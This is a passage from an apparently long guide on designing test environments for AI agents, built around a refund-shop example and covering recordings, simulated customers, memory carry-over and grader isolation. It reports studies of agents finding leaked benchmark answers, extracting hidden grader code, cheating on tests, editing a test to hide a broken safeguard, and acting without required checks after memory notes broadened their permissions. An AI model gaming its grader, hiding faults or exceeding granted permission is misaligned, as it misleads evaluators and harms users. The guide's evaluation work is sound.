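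An evaluator can also build faults into a working copy. In the trade-records benchmark described earlier, Zhang and colleagues used a mock data service that injects temporary faults, duplicate records and misleading summary rows. It generates all of its data from the task's name and a number called a seed, so the same task and seed always produce the same data, and the evaluator knows exactly which records are correct. The shop could build a payment tool that falsely reports a failure on the third payment whenever the seed is 7, so that every agent receives the same false report. With the live service, the evaluator would have to wait for a false report to occur. But such a copy contains only the faults its builder thought of.

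### Why recordings break

Suppose the shop records its payment service while the current agent handles a hundred requests, then replays the recording to a new version of the agent. When the service reports a failed payment, the new version checks the balance before paying again, which would prevent double payments. The old version never made this check, so the recording contains no balance, and the test penalises the new version because the replay program returns an error.

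The longer the task, the more likely a new agent is to make a call that doesn't match the recording. If each call has a 95 per cent chance of matching, and the calls are independent, about 60 per cent of ten-call runs will match throughout, but only about 36 per cent of twenty-call runs will. If the evaluator discards the other runs, the result covers only the cases in which the new agent behaved like the old one.

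A recorded answer can also become out of date within a single run. Suppose an agent reads an order, sees 40 euros outstanding, pays, and reads the order again. If the replay program looks up answers by request alone, it returns the first reading again, and this outdated answer causes the agent to pay twice. Replaying the answers in the sequence in which they were recorded would fix this case, but it would fail if the agent being tested read the order even one more or one fewer time than the recorded agent did.

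When the agent makes a request that nobody recorded, the replay program can return an error, use the closest recorded answer, pass the request to the live service or ask a language model to invent a reply. All of these can distort the result, so the evaluator should count the runs in which it happens. Two such runs out of a hundred can change the success rate by at most 2 points, but if there are forty, the evaluator needs a working copy of the shop's system. Recordings are best for data the agent only reads, such as the refund policy.

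### Live websites and frozen copies

A live website has current content and real faults, but it soon changes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that the correct answers to research tasks shift as the pages behind them change. Two agents run on the same benchmark two months apart may therefore have taken different tests. The post *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents?* warns that test runs also change the web by leaving traces online, which search engines index and later agents find.

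A frozen copy avoids these problems and lets the evaluator inspect the site's stored data. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks in a web browser, checks this data to confirm that the agent placed an order, because a confirmation page alone does not prove it. An evaluator could not run that check on somebody else's live shop.

Even a frozen test drifts if it still depends on something outside it. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose environments change when the outside software they depend on changes. The audit found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, and fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points across 19 agents. The agents' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). The defects also included badly written instructions and faulty checks, so these figures don't isolate the effect of drift.

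Frozen content has the opposite problem, because models learn it. The Decoder reported on LiveBrowseComp, a 2026 set of search questions about recent events. Three models solved many questions from the older BrowseComp, whose questions don't change, in very few steps. The researchers think the models were confirming what they already knew. The same models searched for far longer on the recent questions. Measuring how well an agent searches therefore requires fresh material. A copy made shortly before the test gives every agent the same recent pages, though it will also age.

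### When the agent finds the test's answers

An agent with web access may also find the test's answers online. To measure how often this happens, Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (*Search-Time Data Contamination*, 2025) ran three Perplexity search agents on three benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 expert-written questions; SimpleQA, which has short factual questions; and GPQA, which has difficult science questions. They logged every source the agents retrieved and flagged a question if any source was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts data sets.

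The researchers flagged about 3.4 per cent of the questions on HLE, 1.0 to 1.2 per cent on SimpleQA and 1.9 to 4.2 per cent on GPQA. On HLE, one agent scored over 10 points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest, and another scored 20 points higher. The flagged questions might have been easier, so the researchers ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15 per cent, which suggests that the leaked answers had helped. Even if the drop is 15 percentage points, the leak adds only about half a point to the overall HLE score, because it affects 3.4 per cent of the questions.

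Hugging Face is probably not the only source of leaks. When Han and colleagues restricted the agents to pages dated before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, most visibly for one agent on HLE. Some of the excluded pages may have contained answers copied from the benchmark, but others may have held useful information unrelated to it. The date filter was also unreliable for pages without a recorded date. None of the restrictions changed the overall GPQA score much, because the models could answer most of its questions without searching. The researchers also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never opened a Hugging Face page. The leak rate therefore depends on the search tool as well as the benchmark.

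A later study looked beyond one site. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested six medical benchmarks and distinguished three kinds of leak. A search may return links to the benchmark, a page may contain the question or its source without the answer, or a page may contain both the question and the answer. Only the last kind helped consistently. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the main agent they tested had the right answer 19 per cent of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79 per cent of the time one turn later. (The first figure is low partly because they counted turns without any answer as wrong.)

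Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflate scores by up to 4 per cent on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. This seems to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8 per cent) and its score on the 77 for which its searches returned no links to the benchmark (20.8 per cent). But they detected a leaked answer for only three questions, which could add about 2 points at most. The inflation may be larger on MedMCQA, where the agent found leaked answers to 24 per cent of the questions and got about 95 per cent of those right. Without web search, it scored 72 per cent on the whole set. If it had got only 72 per cent of the leaked questions right, its total would have been roughly 5 points lower.

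A high leak rate does not always inflate a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. It scored 99 per cent with search and 97 per cent without, so the leaks can't have added much.

The best correction for a leak is to block it and rerun the question. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved detector flagged 11 BrowseComp questions that a group of agents had answered in an unintended way. After the company blocked the leaks and reran the questions, eight answers were still correct, and the score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent. Marking all 11 as wrong would have understated what the agents could do.

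The shop's requests are private, so their answers are not online, but a working copy of the order records can still reveal them to the agent. If the evaluator copies today's database, an old order already shows the refund that staff paid. The copy has to show each order as it stood when the customer wrote in.

### How a language model plays the customer

The standard way to simulate a customer comes from tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A language model receives written instructions with the customer's goal and constraints, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and writes the customer's messages. Its replies depend on what the agent asks, so the test includes the feedback between agent and customer. The agent can use its tools and must follow the company's policy. A program then compares the final database with the expected one and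 checks that the agent told the customer everything the task required. Tau²-bench, a 2025 successor, lets the simulated customer also act on the shared environment.

These simulated customers may not behave like real people. Early comparisons of simulated and real users mostly covered chat. In 2025, Lu and colleagues found that simulated shoppers' sequences of actions differed substantially from those in records of real online shopping. Naous and colleagues found that models that are better assistants are not better at simulating users.

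In 2026, two groups replaced tau-bench's simulated customer with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues first showed that an agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks and changed only the customer model. The agent succeeded on 67.0 per cent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

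They then chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. They defined difficulty by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, so its average success rate with the simulator was necessarily 50 per cent. With the American participants it was 45.2 per cent. The simulator underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with people. It overestimated success on tasks of moderate difficulty, where the agent succeeded 60 per cent of the time with the simulator and 39.0 per cent with people.

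The error on the hardest tasks may come partly from how the researchers chose them. An agent that succeeds on a task one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks in the hardest group were probably easier than they looked. The overestimate on moderate tasks is harder to explain this way, but it is based on only three tasks.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 451 people, 31 simulators and all 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8 per cent of the time. Simulators gave more information at the start than people did and pushed back less when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite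 and 1 per cent were short, compared with 15 per cent and 29 per cent of the messages people wrote.

The agent did worse with four specialised simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. When the researchers told one general-purpose simulator to act more like the people in the study, some of its behaviour became more human, but it resembled people less overall and predicted the agent's success less accurately.

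Simulated customers usually make an agent look better than it is with people, but an evaluator can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount. In the refund shop, the error could go either way. A simulated customer who volunteers the order number and a clear complaint makes the agent's job easier. But one who politely accepts wrong refusals would never make the complaints that raised the shop's count from 87 to 93. It also wouldn't threaten a bad review, so the test would miss the loop through the notes file.

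An average can also hide differences between groups of customers, and testing with a single simulated customer would not reveal them. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

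The human results are not a perfect standard either, because the participants were playing a role. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62 per cent of the failures with people and 40 per cent of those with simulators. Real customers also misunderstand things, but someone seeking their own refund is less likely to forget what they want than a participant following a page of instructions.

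### How many human conversations the shop needs

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. A tester can use the results with people to correct the simulated success rate. Suppose the shop runs 200 requests with both the simulator and a person. The agent succeeds on 40 only with the simulator and on 16 only with the person. The simulator therefore overstates success by 12 percentage points, give or take about 7. If a very large simulated test gives a success rate of 78 per cent, the corrected estimate is 66 per cent, also give or take about 7 points.

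The 200 human conversations alone would give 66 per cent with about the same margin of error, so the large simulated test adds almost nothing to the estimate of the absolute rate. It would add more if simulated and human customers led to the same result on more of the requests. The simulator is still useful for comparing many versions of the agent cheaply, provided a few of them rank in the same order when tested with human customers.

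The evaluator should also check that the simulator follows its instructions, because an agent can fail when the simulated customer gives the wrong order number. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores only how well the simulator follows instructions, separately from the agent's performance, so a simulator could score high and still be nothing like a person.

### The machine that runs the test

For an agent that runs commands, the computer is part of the environment too. Anthropic ran the Terminal-Bench 2.0 perturbation test described in the previous section because its own scores did not match the official leaderboard, although both used the benchmark's recommended memory and processing power.

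The difference came from how each system enforced those amounts. Anthropic set each container's guaranteed memory equal to its upper limit, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider let containers temporarily exceed the recommended amount.

Anthropic repeated the test on 227 problems from the programming benchmark SWE-bench, running each ten times. Five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, compared with 6 points for removing all limits on Terminal-Bench, and Anthropic reports no significance test for the smaller difference. The main effect went in the same direction for several of Anthropic's own models, but the company did not rigorously test other companies' models. It suggests being skeptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched the resources.

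Time limits can have a similar effect. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes reached the eight-hour limit in Terminal-Bench 4.0, while the strongest models rarely or never did. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the units in which models read and write text) on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

The refund agent needs little memory, but timing could matter a lot. If its harness stops waiting for a payment after ten seconds and the payment service sometimes takes twelve, the agent sees a failure even though the payment goes through, and it may pay again. A working copy that answers instantly would never produce that double payment, so the copy needs realistic delays as well as realistic answers.

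### Guidance from the safety institutes, and where realism conflicts with isolation

In December 2025, the directors of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes government AI safety institutes, discussed what makes a good evaluation. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), which the Singaporean institute published in July, turns that discussion into advice. For the test environment it has four recommendations:

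- **Realistic access.** Evaluators should reach the system as its users do, with the same tools, safeguards and filters.
- **Memory and session state.** The environment should include stored memory and any past interactions that may influence behaviour.
- **Faithful tool connections.** The test should reproduce how the system connects to its tools and what they return.
- **Isolation.** The test should not affect live systems in unexpected ways.

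Singapore AISI adds that it explored these practices in a joint agent test with its Korean counterpart. The guidance includes no results from that test, so it does not show how much each practice changes a score. It also does not explain what to do when the first three recommendations conflict with the fourth.

They conflict whenever the agent can change something that matters. The most realistic payment tool sends real money, and the most realistic web access includes sites whose owners never agreed to take part in a test. Coding tests have the same problem. For the reruns described in the previous section, Cursor limited the agents' network access to downloads from approved software registries, which removed the published solutions but also pages that a programmer would normally consult. Cursor therefore prefers tests built on private code, which has no published solutions, so that agents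 can keep their usual tools.

An agent can read from live systems and write only to a copy if nothing it writes affects what it reads. In the shop, a payment should change the balance the agent reads. If the agent paid 40 euros in the copy and then read the live order, it would still see 40 euros outstanding and pay again. Parts of the system that share information therefore need to be in the same copy. The evaluator can still use the live system to check that copy, for example by comparing how often each reports a failed payment.

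### Choices for the refund agent

The choices below suit a claim about how the whole agent will perform next month. If the claim is only about the agent's individual decisions, most of these parts could be recordings or stubs.

| Part | Representation | Reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order records | Working copy | Payments must change what the agent reads next | Each order looks as it did when the customer wrote in |
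| Payment tool | Working copy that shares data with the order records | The test needs false failures without moving real money | Failure rates and delays match the live service |
| Refund policy page | Recording | The agent only reads it | The recording matches the current page |
| Customer, when comparing versions | Language model | It is cheap and replies to what the agent writes | A few versions rank the same with people |
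| Customer, for an absolute success rate | People, on about 200 requests | Simulators usually overstate success | The sample includes different kinds of customer, and some who give up |
| Courier | Recording for tracking, working copy for ordering collections | Only orders have consequences | No test order reaches a real driver |
| Bank's fraud filter | Stub at its normal setting | A live filter would need real payments | A perturbation test shows no effect that matters |
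| Notes file | The real file format and code | Notes must be able to affect later requests | The starting contents match the claim |
| Model provider's servers | Live service | The shop will use the same one | Runs cover several days and times of day |
| Test machine | The same limits as in use | Memory and time limits can change the score | Scores hold at a slightly higher limit |

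## Deciding when a test starts and ends: memory, resets and traces

The refund agent's notes file and the order records both change as the agent works, so each request in a test may start with changes left by earlier ones. The evaluator has to decide which changes to keep and which to erase. The result also depends on when the test ends. In the first section's example, an evaluator counts 87 good outcomes if the test stops when the agent closes the conversation, and 93 if the evaluator waits for complaints.

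### What each episode inherits

An episode can leave changes in the agent's memory, in its environment, or in both.

| What carries over | In the refund shop | Claim it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Notes and order records return to a saved state before each request | How well the agent handles one request from that state | It misses anything that builds up |
| The agent's memory | The notes stay, but the order records go back | What the agent gains or loses from experience | Notes can contradict the restored records |
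| The environment's state | The notes file starts empty, but the records keep earlier payments | How a new agent copes with a system that others have used | Later runs may find earlier answers |
| Both | The test resets nothing | How the whole system performs over a period | Runs depend on one another |

*Use and Disuse* (2026) describes a test in which the agent kept only its memory between episodes, while the environment reset. The tasks were simulated household tasks and science experiments. In the refund shop, this design could confuse the agent, for example if it had a note that it had already refunded order 118 but the restored record showed the order as unpaid.

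An evaluator can reset an agent to a used notes file instead of an empty one by saving the file after three months of use and starting every episode from a copy. The episodes then don't affect one another, and the agent still has a realistic memory. But the result applies only to that file, so a claim about three-month-old notes in general requires several files that were built up separately.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) measures what memory contributes by subtracting the score of an agent that starts afresh from the score of one that keeps its experience, on matched tasks. If the refund agent settles 74 per cent of requests with its notes and 70 per cent without them, the difference is 4 points. The paper warns that the cause of such a difference may be unclear, because the agent may have kept its conversation history and the state of its tools as well as its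 notes. The evaluator should therefore vary only the notes.

### How much information dependent runs carry

Suppose that early in a stream of 100 requests, an agent has a 50 per cent chance of writing a misleading note. It handles 80 per cent of requests correctly without the note and 60 per cent with it. The average over many streams is 70 per cent, but any single stream will score near 80 or near 60 per cent, even if the streams are made longer.

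The correlation r between two runs in the same stream is the variance of the streams' success rates (0.1² = 0.01) divided by the variance of a single result (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21), or about 0.05. If every pair of runs has this correlation and each result has variance v, the average of n runs has variance v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. For independent runs it would be v/n. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would carry the same information, is therefore

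n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 runs and an r of 0.05, this is about 17. The margin of error around a 70 per cent success rate grows from 9 points to 22. Making the stream longer hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, which is 20 here. Starting more streams helps much more:

| Design, always 100 runs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| One stream of 100 | 17 |
| Four streams of 25 | 45 |
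| Ten streams of 10 | 69 |
| A full reset before every run | 100 |

One stream can't reveal r, because all its runs share the same note or lack of one. The results in an 80 per cent stream look independent. To estimate r, the evaluator has to start several streams from scratch and see how much they differ. Short streams give more information per run, but they can't show what happens after three months. The assumption of equal correlation is also crude, because a note about kettles will mostly affect requests about kettles.

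Runs can depend on one another even if the agent has no memory. Anthropic lists leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources as shared state that can make several runs fail together. It recommends starting each run in a clean environment.

### Signs of carry-over

An evaluator should suspect carry-over if failures cluster in time, if later runs finish unusually quickly, or if an agent mentions something that only an earlier run contained. Another sign is a score that depends on the order of the tasks. The evaluator can check for this as follows:

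1. Put the same tasks into several random orders.
2. Run each order more than once, clearing the memory only at the start of each stream.
3. See whether scores differ more between orders than between repeats of one order.
4. Run the tasks again with a reset before each one, and compare.

The last step is necessary because notes that help or harm every later task equally would produce the same score in any order. Random orders also make it possible to look for a trend within the streams. Hard tasks are equally likely to come early or late, so difficulty can't explain a fall in success from the first tasks to the last.

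*On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of check on two methods that let an agent write down lessons after each task. On WebArena's browser tasks in their usual order, an agent using one of the methods, ReasoningBank, scored 1.5 points higher than the same agent without memory, though that gain could be chance (p = 0.23). When the researchers shuffled the tasks, it scored 4.5 points lower than the agent without memory. The usual order tends to begin with easy tasks, which probably gave the agent better lessons to start with.

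Memory also made results less repeatable. The spread across three runs grew in 17 of 24 comparisons, though three runs give only a rough estimate of it. One case resembles the misleading note above. When a map website failed to load, the agent sometimes estimated distances with a formula for the shortest path across a sphere. This occasionally produced the right answer, so the agent saved the method. Whether and when this happened varied by chance, and the earlier the agent saved the method, the more often it used that method in later tasks.

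Some of the harm arose because the test's boundary left out the user. The agent often noted that it should ask the user for confirmation, which is usually sensible, but an agent that followed this note in the test could wait until its time ran out. When Ye and colleagues gave the program that writes the notes more information about the tasks and the environment, the score in one shuffled order rose from 49.8 to 52.7 per cent, still below the 54.8 per cent scored by the agent without memory.

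Other experiments also suggest that task order affects the scores of agents with memory. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that an agent with memory, built on GPT-4o-mini, scored 44.1 when similar tasks were grouped and 39.6 when tasks were in random order. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) attributes a standard deviation of 1.8 points to task order and 1.1 to the model's random sampling. If the two are independent, order accounts for almost three quarters of their combined variance. Order should hardly matter without memory. *Speculate with Memory* (2026), which tests speeding agents up by predicting their next steps, reports that accuracy without memory varied by at most 1.6 points across three task orders.

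### Whether memory improves performance

The length of the test can decide the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave a coding agent a stream of visual puzzles and full control over its own memory. Its accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | No memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
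| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

After 400 steps, memory had helped one model, hurt two and made no difference to the other. An evaluator who stopped at each model's highest score would have concluded that memory helps them all. The decline from the peak partly reflects chance, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Comparing the first and last columns avoids this problem, but doesn't clearly show whether memory helps or hurts overall.

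Another of their experiments is stronger evidence that repeated rewriting does damage. They took 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory at least once in ten tries, and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. Over ten runs, its average accuracy was 58.5 per cent without memory, 55.1 per cent after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5 per cent after ten passes. Choosing puzzles the model could already solve somewhat inflates the first figure but can't explain the fall from 55.1 to 38.5 per cent. On ALFWorld, a memory that a model updated batch by batch led to scores 17 to 38 points lower than one it wrote from the same experiences in a single step. Raw records of past attempts often worked about as well as the lessons.

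Even a real gain may not come from what the agent learned. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes agents that ran a series of research tasks on energy systems. Before each task, an agent received notes from its earlier tasks, notes from an unrelated series, or no notes. For two of the models, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5.4, unrelated notes improved the final results about as much as relevant ones. Perhaps any notes about research encourage better habits. If the study had compared relevant notes only with no notes, the whole gain would have seemed to come from experience. The shop's evaluator should therefore also test the agent with a notes file from a different kind of business.

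The type of task also matters. According to *Memory Tax* (2026), on web tasks, condensing experience into strategies could beat simply retrieving similar past attempts, but on tasks with tools, several such methods did worse. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark designed to reward learning, where keeping recent history in the context outperformed several purpose-built memory systems. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a test with an empty memory understates what the agent will do in use.

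### Whether memory makes agents less safe

The evidence on safety is more consistent, and most of it is unfavourable. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent build up a memory of strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, then asked it to write harmful programs. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of these requests without the memory and 54.4 per cent with it. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The comparison was with an empty memory, so some of the change may come from the extra text in the context rather than the strategies themselves.

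They also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's past experience favoured a bad shortcut. In one example, a service agent has seen refunds followed by good ratings and starts to offer refunds nobody asked for, much as in the refund agent's notes loop. Leading models of 2025 took the option that had worked before, against the interests of the user or the business, in more than 60 per cent of cases. Because the researchers wrote the experiences by hand, the results show how models use such memories, but not how often they would form them.

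Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Remembering More, Risking More* why counting problems over time isn't enough. They ran an email assistant on an Enron employee's real mailbox from the period before the company collapsed. Violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated whether or not the assistant had memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

To separate the two effects, they saved the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each saved copy with the same 40 messages, without letting the agent store anything new. They counted a violation only if the agent with memory committed it, the agent without memory didn't, and the unsafe content came from the memory. In two simulated offices, the violation rate rose to between 30 and 50 per cent for systems that searched their whole memory, but mostly stayed between 10 and 20 per cent for one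 that used recent material. The rate still rose when the order was shuffled, so here the amount of stored material mattered more than its order.

The rise in these rates over time is better evidence than their level. The messages were chosen because at least one system had failed on them, so the level indicates little about how often violations happen in normal use. The measure also leaves out cases in which memory prevented a violation.

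*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied notes that agents wrote during harmless work. In one experiment, a user asked an agent to stop seeking confirmation for small jobs such as deleting an old to-do file. In a new session with the resulting note, the agent faced simulated high-stakes decisions, such as whether to make a large payment to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66 to 81 per cent of episodes, depending on the type of task, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 per cent. Without memory, both did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

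A full transcript of the earlier session usually did less harm than the note. Of 599 notes, 93 per cent recorded broader permission than the user had given. But the breadth of that permission did not reliably predict unsafe actions, so reading the notes file cannot replace running the agent with it. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke harm and tested mostly Anthropic's models, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown.

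### Traces outside the agent

Clearing an agent's memory does not remove what the agent has left elsewhere. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading about earlier attempts in the project files' version history, even though each run began with a new conversation.

Biologists call coordination through marks in the surroundings *stigmergy*, as when ants follow a scent trail. Agents can do something similar without intending to communicate. A refund agent might write "customer already compensated" in an order's comment field, and an agent in a later run might accept this as fact. Test runs also leave traces on the web, as mentioned in the previous section. Unlike answers that people publish, these traces increase as evaluators run more tests.

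The diagram of feedback loops already shows where each tool can write, so the evaluator can use it to check which later runs can read from those places. Putting a unique random code in each run's data makes some leaks easy to detect, because no other run should receive that code. This check will miss a trace that an agent has rephrased. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used a similar method to detect exposed passwords.

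Restoring a saved copy of the whole environment removes any traces agents left inside it. Nobody can restore the public web, so the evaluator has to block the routes agents could use to write to it, or use a frozen copy. Web searches and page requests are possible routes too, because the receiving site may store or publish them.

### Loops slower than the test

Some effects of an agent's actions return too slowly for a test to capture. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that websites usually change too slowly for repeated tests on the live web to be practical. Customers can also respond slowly. Suppose that 20 customers threaten a bad review in the first month and the agent gives in to half of them, making 10 undue refunds. If each success leads an average of 2.6 people to try the same thing the next month, and the agent still gives in to half, undue refunds grow by a factor of 0.5 × 2.6, or 1.3, every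 month. They reach 13 in the second month, 22 in the fourth and 233 in the thirteenth. A two-month trial would show only the rise from 10 to 13, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

The evaluator can still measure part of this loop before release by having simulated customers make threats. If the agent gives in to 5 per cent of them, each success would have to lead to more than 20 new threats for the problem to grow. The test can't measure how many new threats a success will lead to, and the 5 per cent rate may rise as the notes file fills up.

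Monitoring after release can detect the growth if someone counts undue refunds. If these stayed at an average of 10 a month, an alarm set at 20 would go off by chance about once in 24 years. With the growth above, it would probably go off by the fourth month. But Anthropic points out that monitoring has no known correct answers to compare against, and customers who receive too much don't complain. If the shop handles 1,000 requests a month and staff check a random 200, they will find about 2 undue refunds in the first month and 4 in the fourth, too few to show a trend. Staff could find nearly all undue refunds by checking every conversation that mentions a review, but they would still need a small random sample to notice tricks they didn't expect.

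The shop can't tell from a rise in undue refunds alone what caused it. Each month, it can run a fixed set of old requests through a copy of the current agent. If those results stay the same while live results get worse, the requests or something else outside the agent has probably changed. The shop can also send a random few per cent of customers to an agent with an empty notes file. If both agents get worse at the same rate, the notes probably aren't the cause.

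Neither comparison proves that customers have learned what the agent accepts. Customers talk to one another, so those assigned to the agent without notes may have heard about the trick too. A release in one country before another would give better evidence, as long as little news passes between the two countries. Monitoring can't prevent the first losses, because it finds problems only after they reach customers.

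### When to test again

Singapore AISI says monitoring after release is essential because an agent's behaviour may shift as connections to other services, patterns of use and the outside world change. It suggests that tests before release should supply a set of cases to repeat, a schedule for reassessment and the conditions that require someone to step in. Anthropic recommends running automated tests after every change to the agent or its model.

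A new model can respond differently to the same kind of notes. Liang and colleagues gave agents notes from ten sessions in which the agents had correctly updated outdated software tests, then ran them on a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. The notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29 to 74 per cent of runs, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18 to 19 per cent. A new model may also worsen the notes it inherits. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues had the weaker GPT-5-nano continue a memory that GPT-5.4 had begun, the memory became less useful to all three models that relied on it.

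Changing the harness or tools can matter just as much. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on two platforms for agents that work on a user's computer, with up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes in memory. The model exposed passwords in two of 20 test cases on one platform and six of 20 on the other. With so few cases, the difference may be due to chance, but it is large enough to justify retesting after a change of platform.

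Memory checks are harder to schedule because memory may change with every request. The shop could repeat its fixed cases after every 200 requests, but the first check should come much sooner. In another of Liang and colleagues' experiments, a correct test failed because a safeguard in the software was broken, and the agent should have reported the problem. After a single session of legitimate test repairs, Sonnet 4.6 changed the test to hide the fault in 52 per cent of episodes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls over what an agent may write to memory, keep, retrieve and delete. If the shop also saves a dated copy of the notes file at each check, it can go back to the last version that passed and find out which later notes caused a failure.

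## Keeping the grader and outside parties beyond the agent's reach

Copies, resets and saved states protect a test only if the agent affects nothing outside what they cover. The *declared boundary* of a test encloses everything the evaluator says the agent can affect, and the *actual boundary* encloses everything it can affect. Both mark the outer edge of the test, not the edge of the system under test.

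Suppose the refund shop's test plan requires the agent to work only on copies, but the agent has a tool that runs commands on the test machine. By mistake, the file with the correct refund for each request is in a folder the tool can read, and the machine still holds a password for the live payment service. If the agent opens the file, it can get all hundred requests right without reading a complaint, so its score no longer measures how well it handles refunds. If it uses the password, it moves the money of people who never agreed to a test, and its score may still look normal. The closure criterion would not reveal those payments because, as with the courier's van, it does not cover effects that only travel outwards.

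### When the agent can reach its grader

A high score is evidence of ability only if an agent without the ability would be unlikely to get it. If a good agent passes 90 per cent of tasks and a poor one passes 30 per cent, a pass is three times as likely from the good agent. If each can read the answers in half of its runs, the pass rates rise to 95 and 65 per cent, and a pass is only about one and a half times as likely from the good agent. An agent that can alter the grader, or the records the grader uses, weakens the evidence in the same way.

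METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. Its result depended on what it did with the runs in which it had caught the model cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
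|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run in the same harness, though it believes the prompts and the wording of tasks also affect how often models cheat.

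METR calls none of the three figures robust. A cheating run doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so counting it as a failure may be too harsh and counting it as a success too generous. Discarding such runs avoids both assumptions, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. All three figures also depend on detection, because a cheat that METR missed counts as a success in each of them. METR did conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.)

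The shop would face the same choice. Suppose its agent gets 45 of 50 simple requests right and 5 wrong. Of 50 hard requests, it gets 10 right and 20 wrong, and it reads the answer file in the other 20. Its success rate is 55 per cent if the cheats count as failures and 75 per cent if they count as successes. Discarding them gives 55 out of 80, or 69 per cent, but simple requests then make up well over half of the sample. Giving simple and hard requests equal weight again lowers the rate to 62 per cent, but this still assumes that the hard requests on which the agent cheated were no harder or easier than the other hard ones. As with answers leaked online, the best remedy is to close the route and rerun those requests. If that is impossible, the evaluator should report the number of cheats and the success rate under each treatment.

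The evaluator can keep the grader out of reach by storing the answers on a machine the agent cannot connect to and grading a copy of the final state after the episode ends. The agent must be able to edit order records, so if the grader reads the amount due from them, the agent can make a wrong refund look right by changing that amount. The grader should take the amount due from its own data instead.

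### A failed test that served the customer

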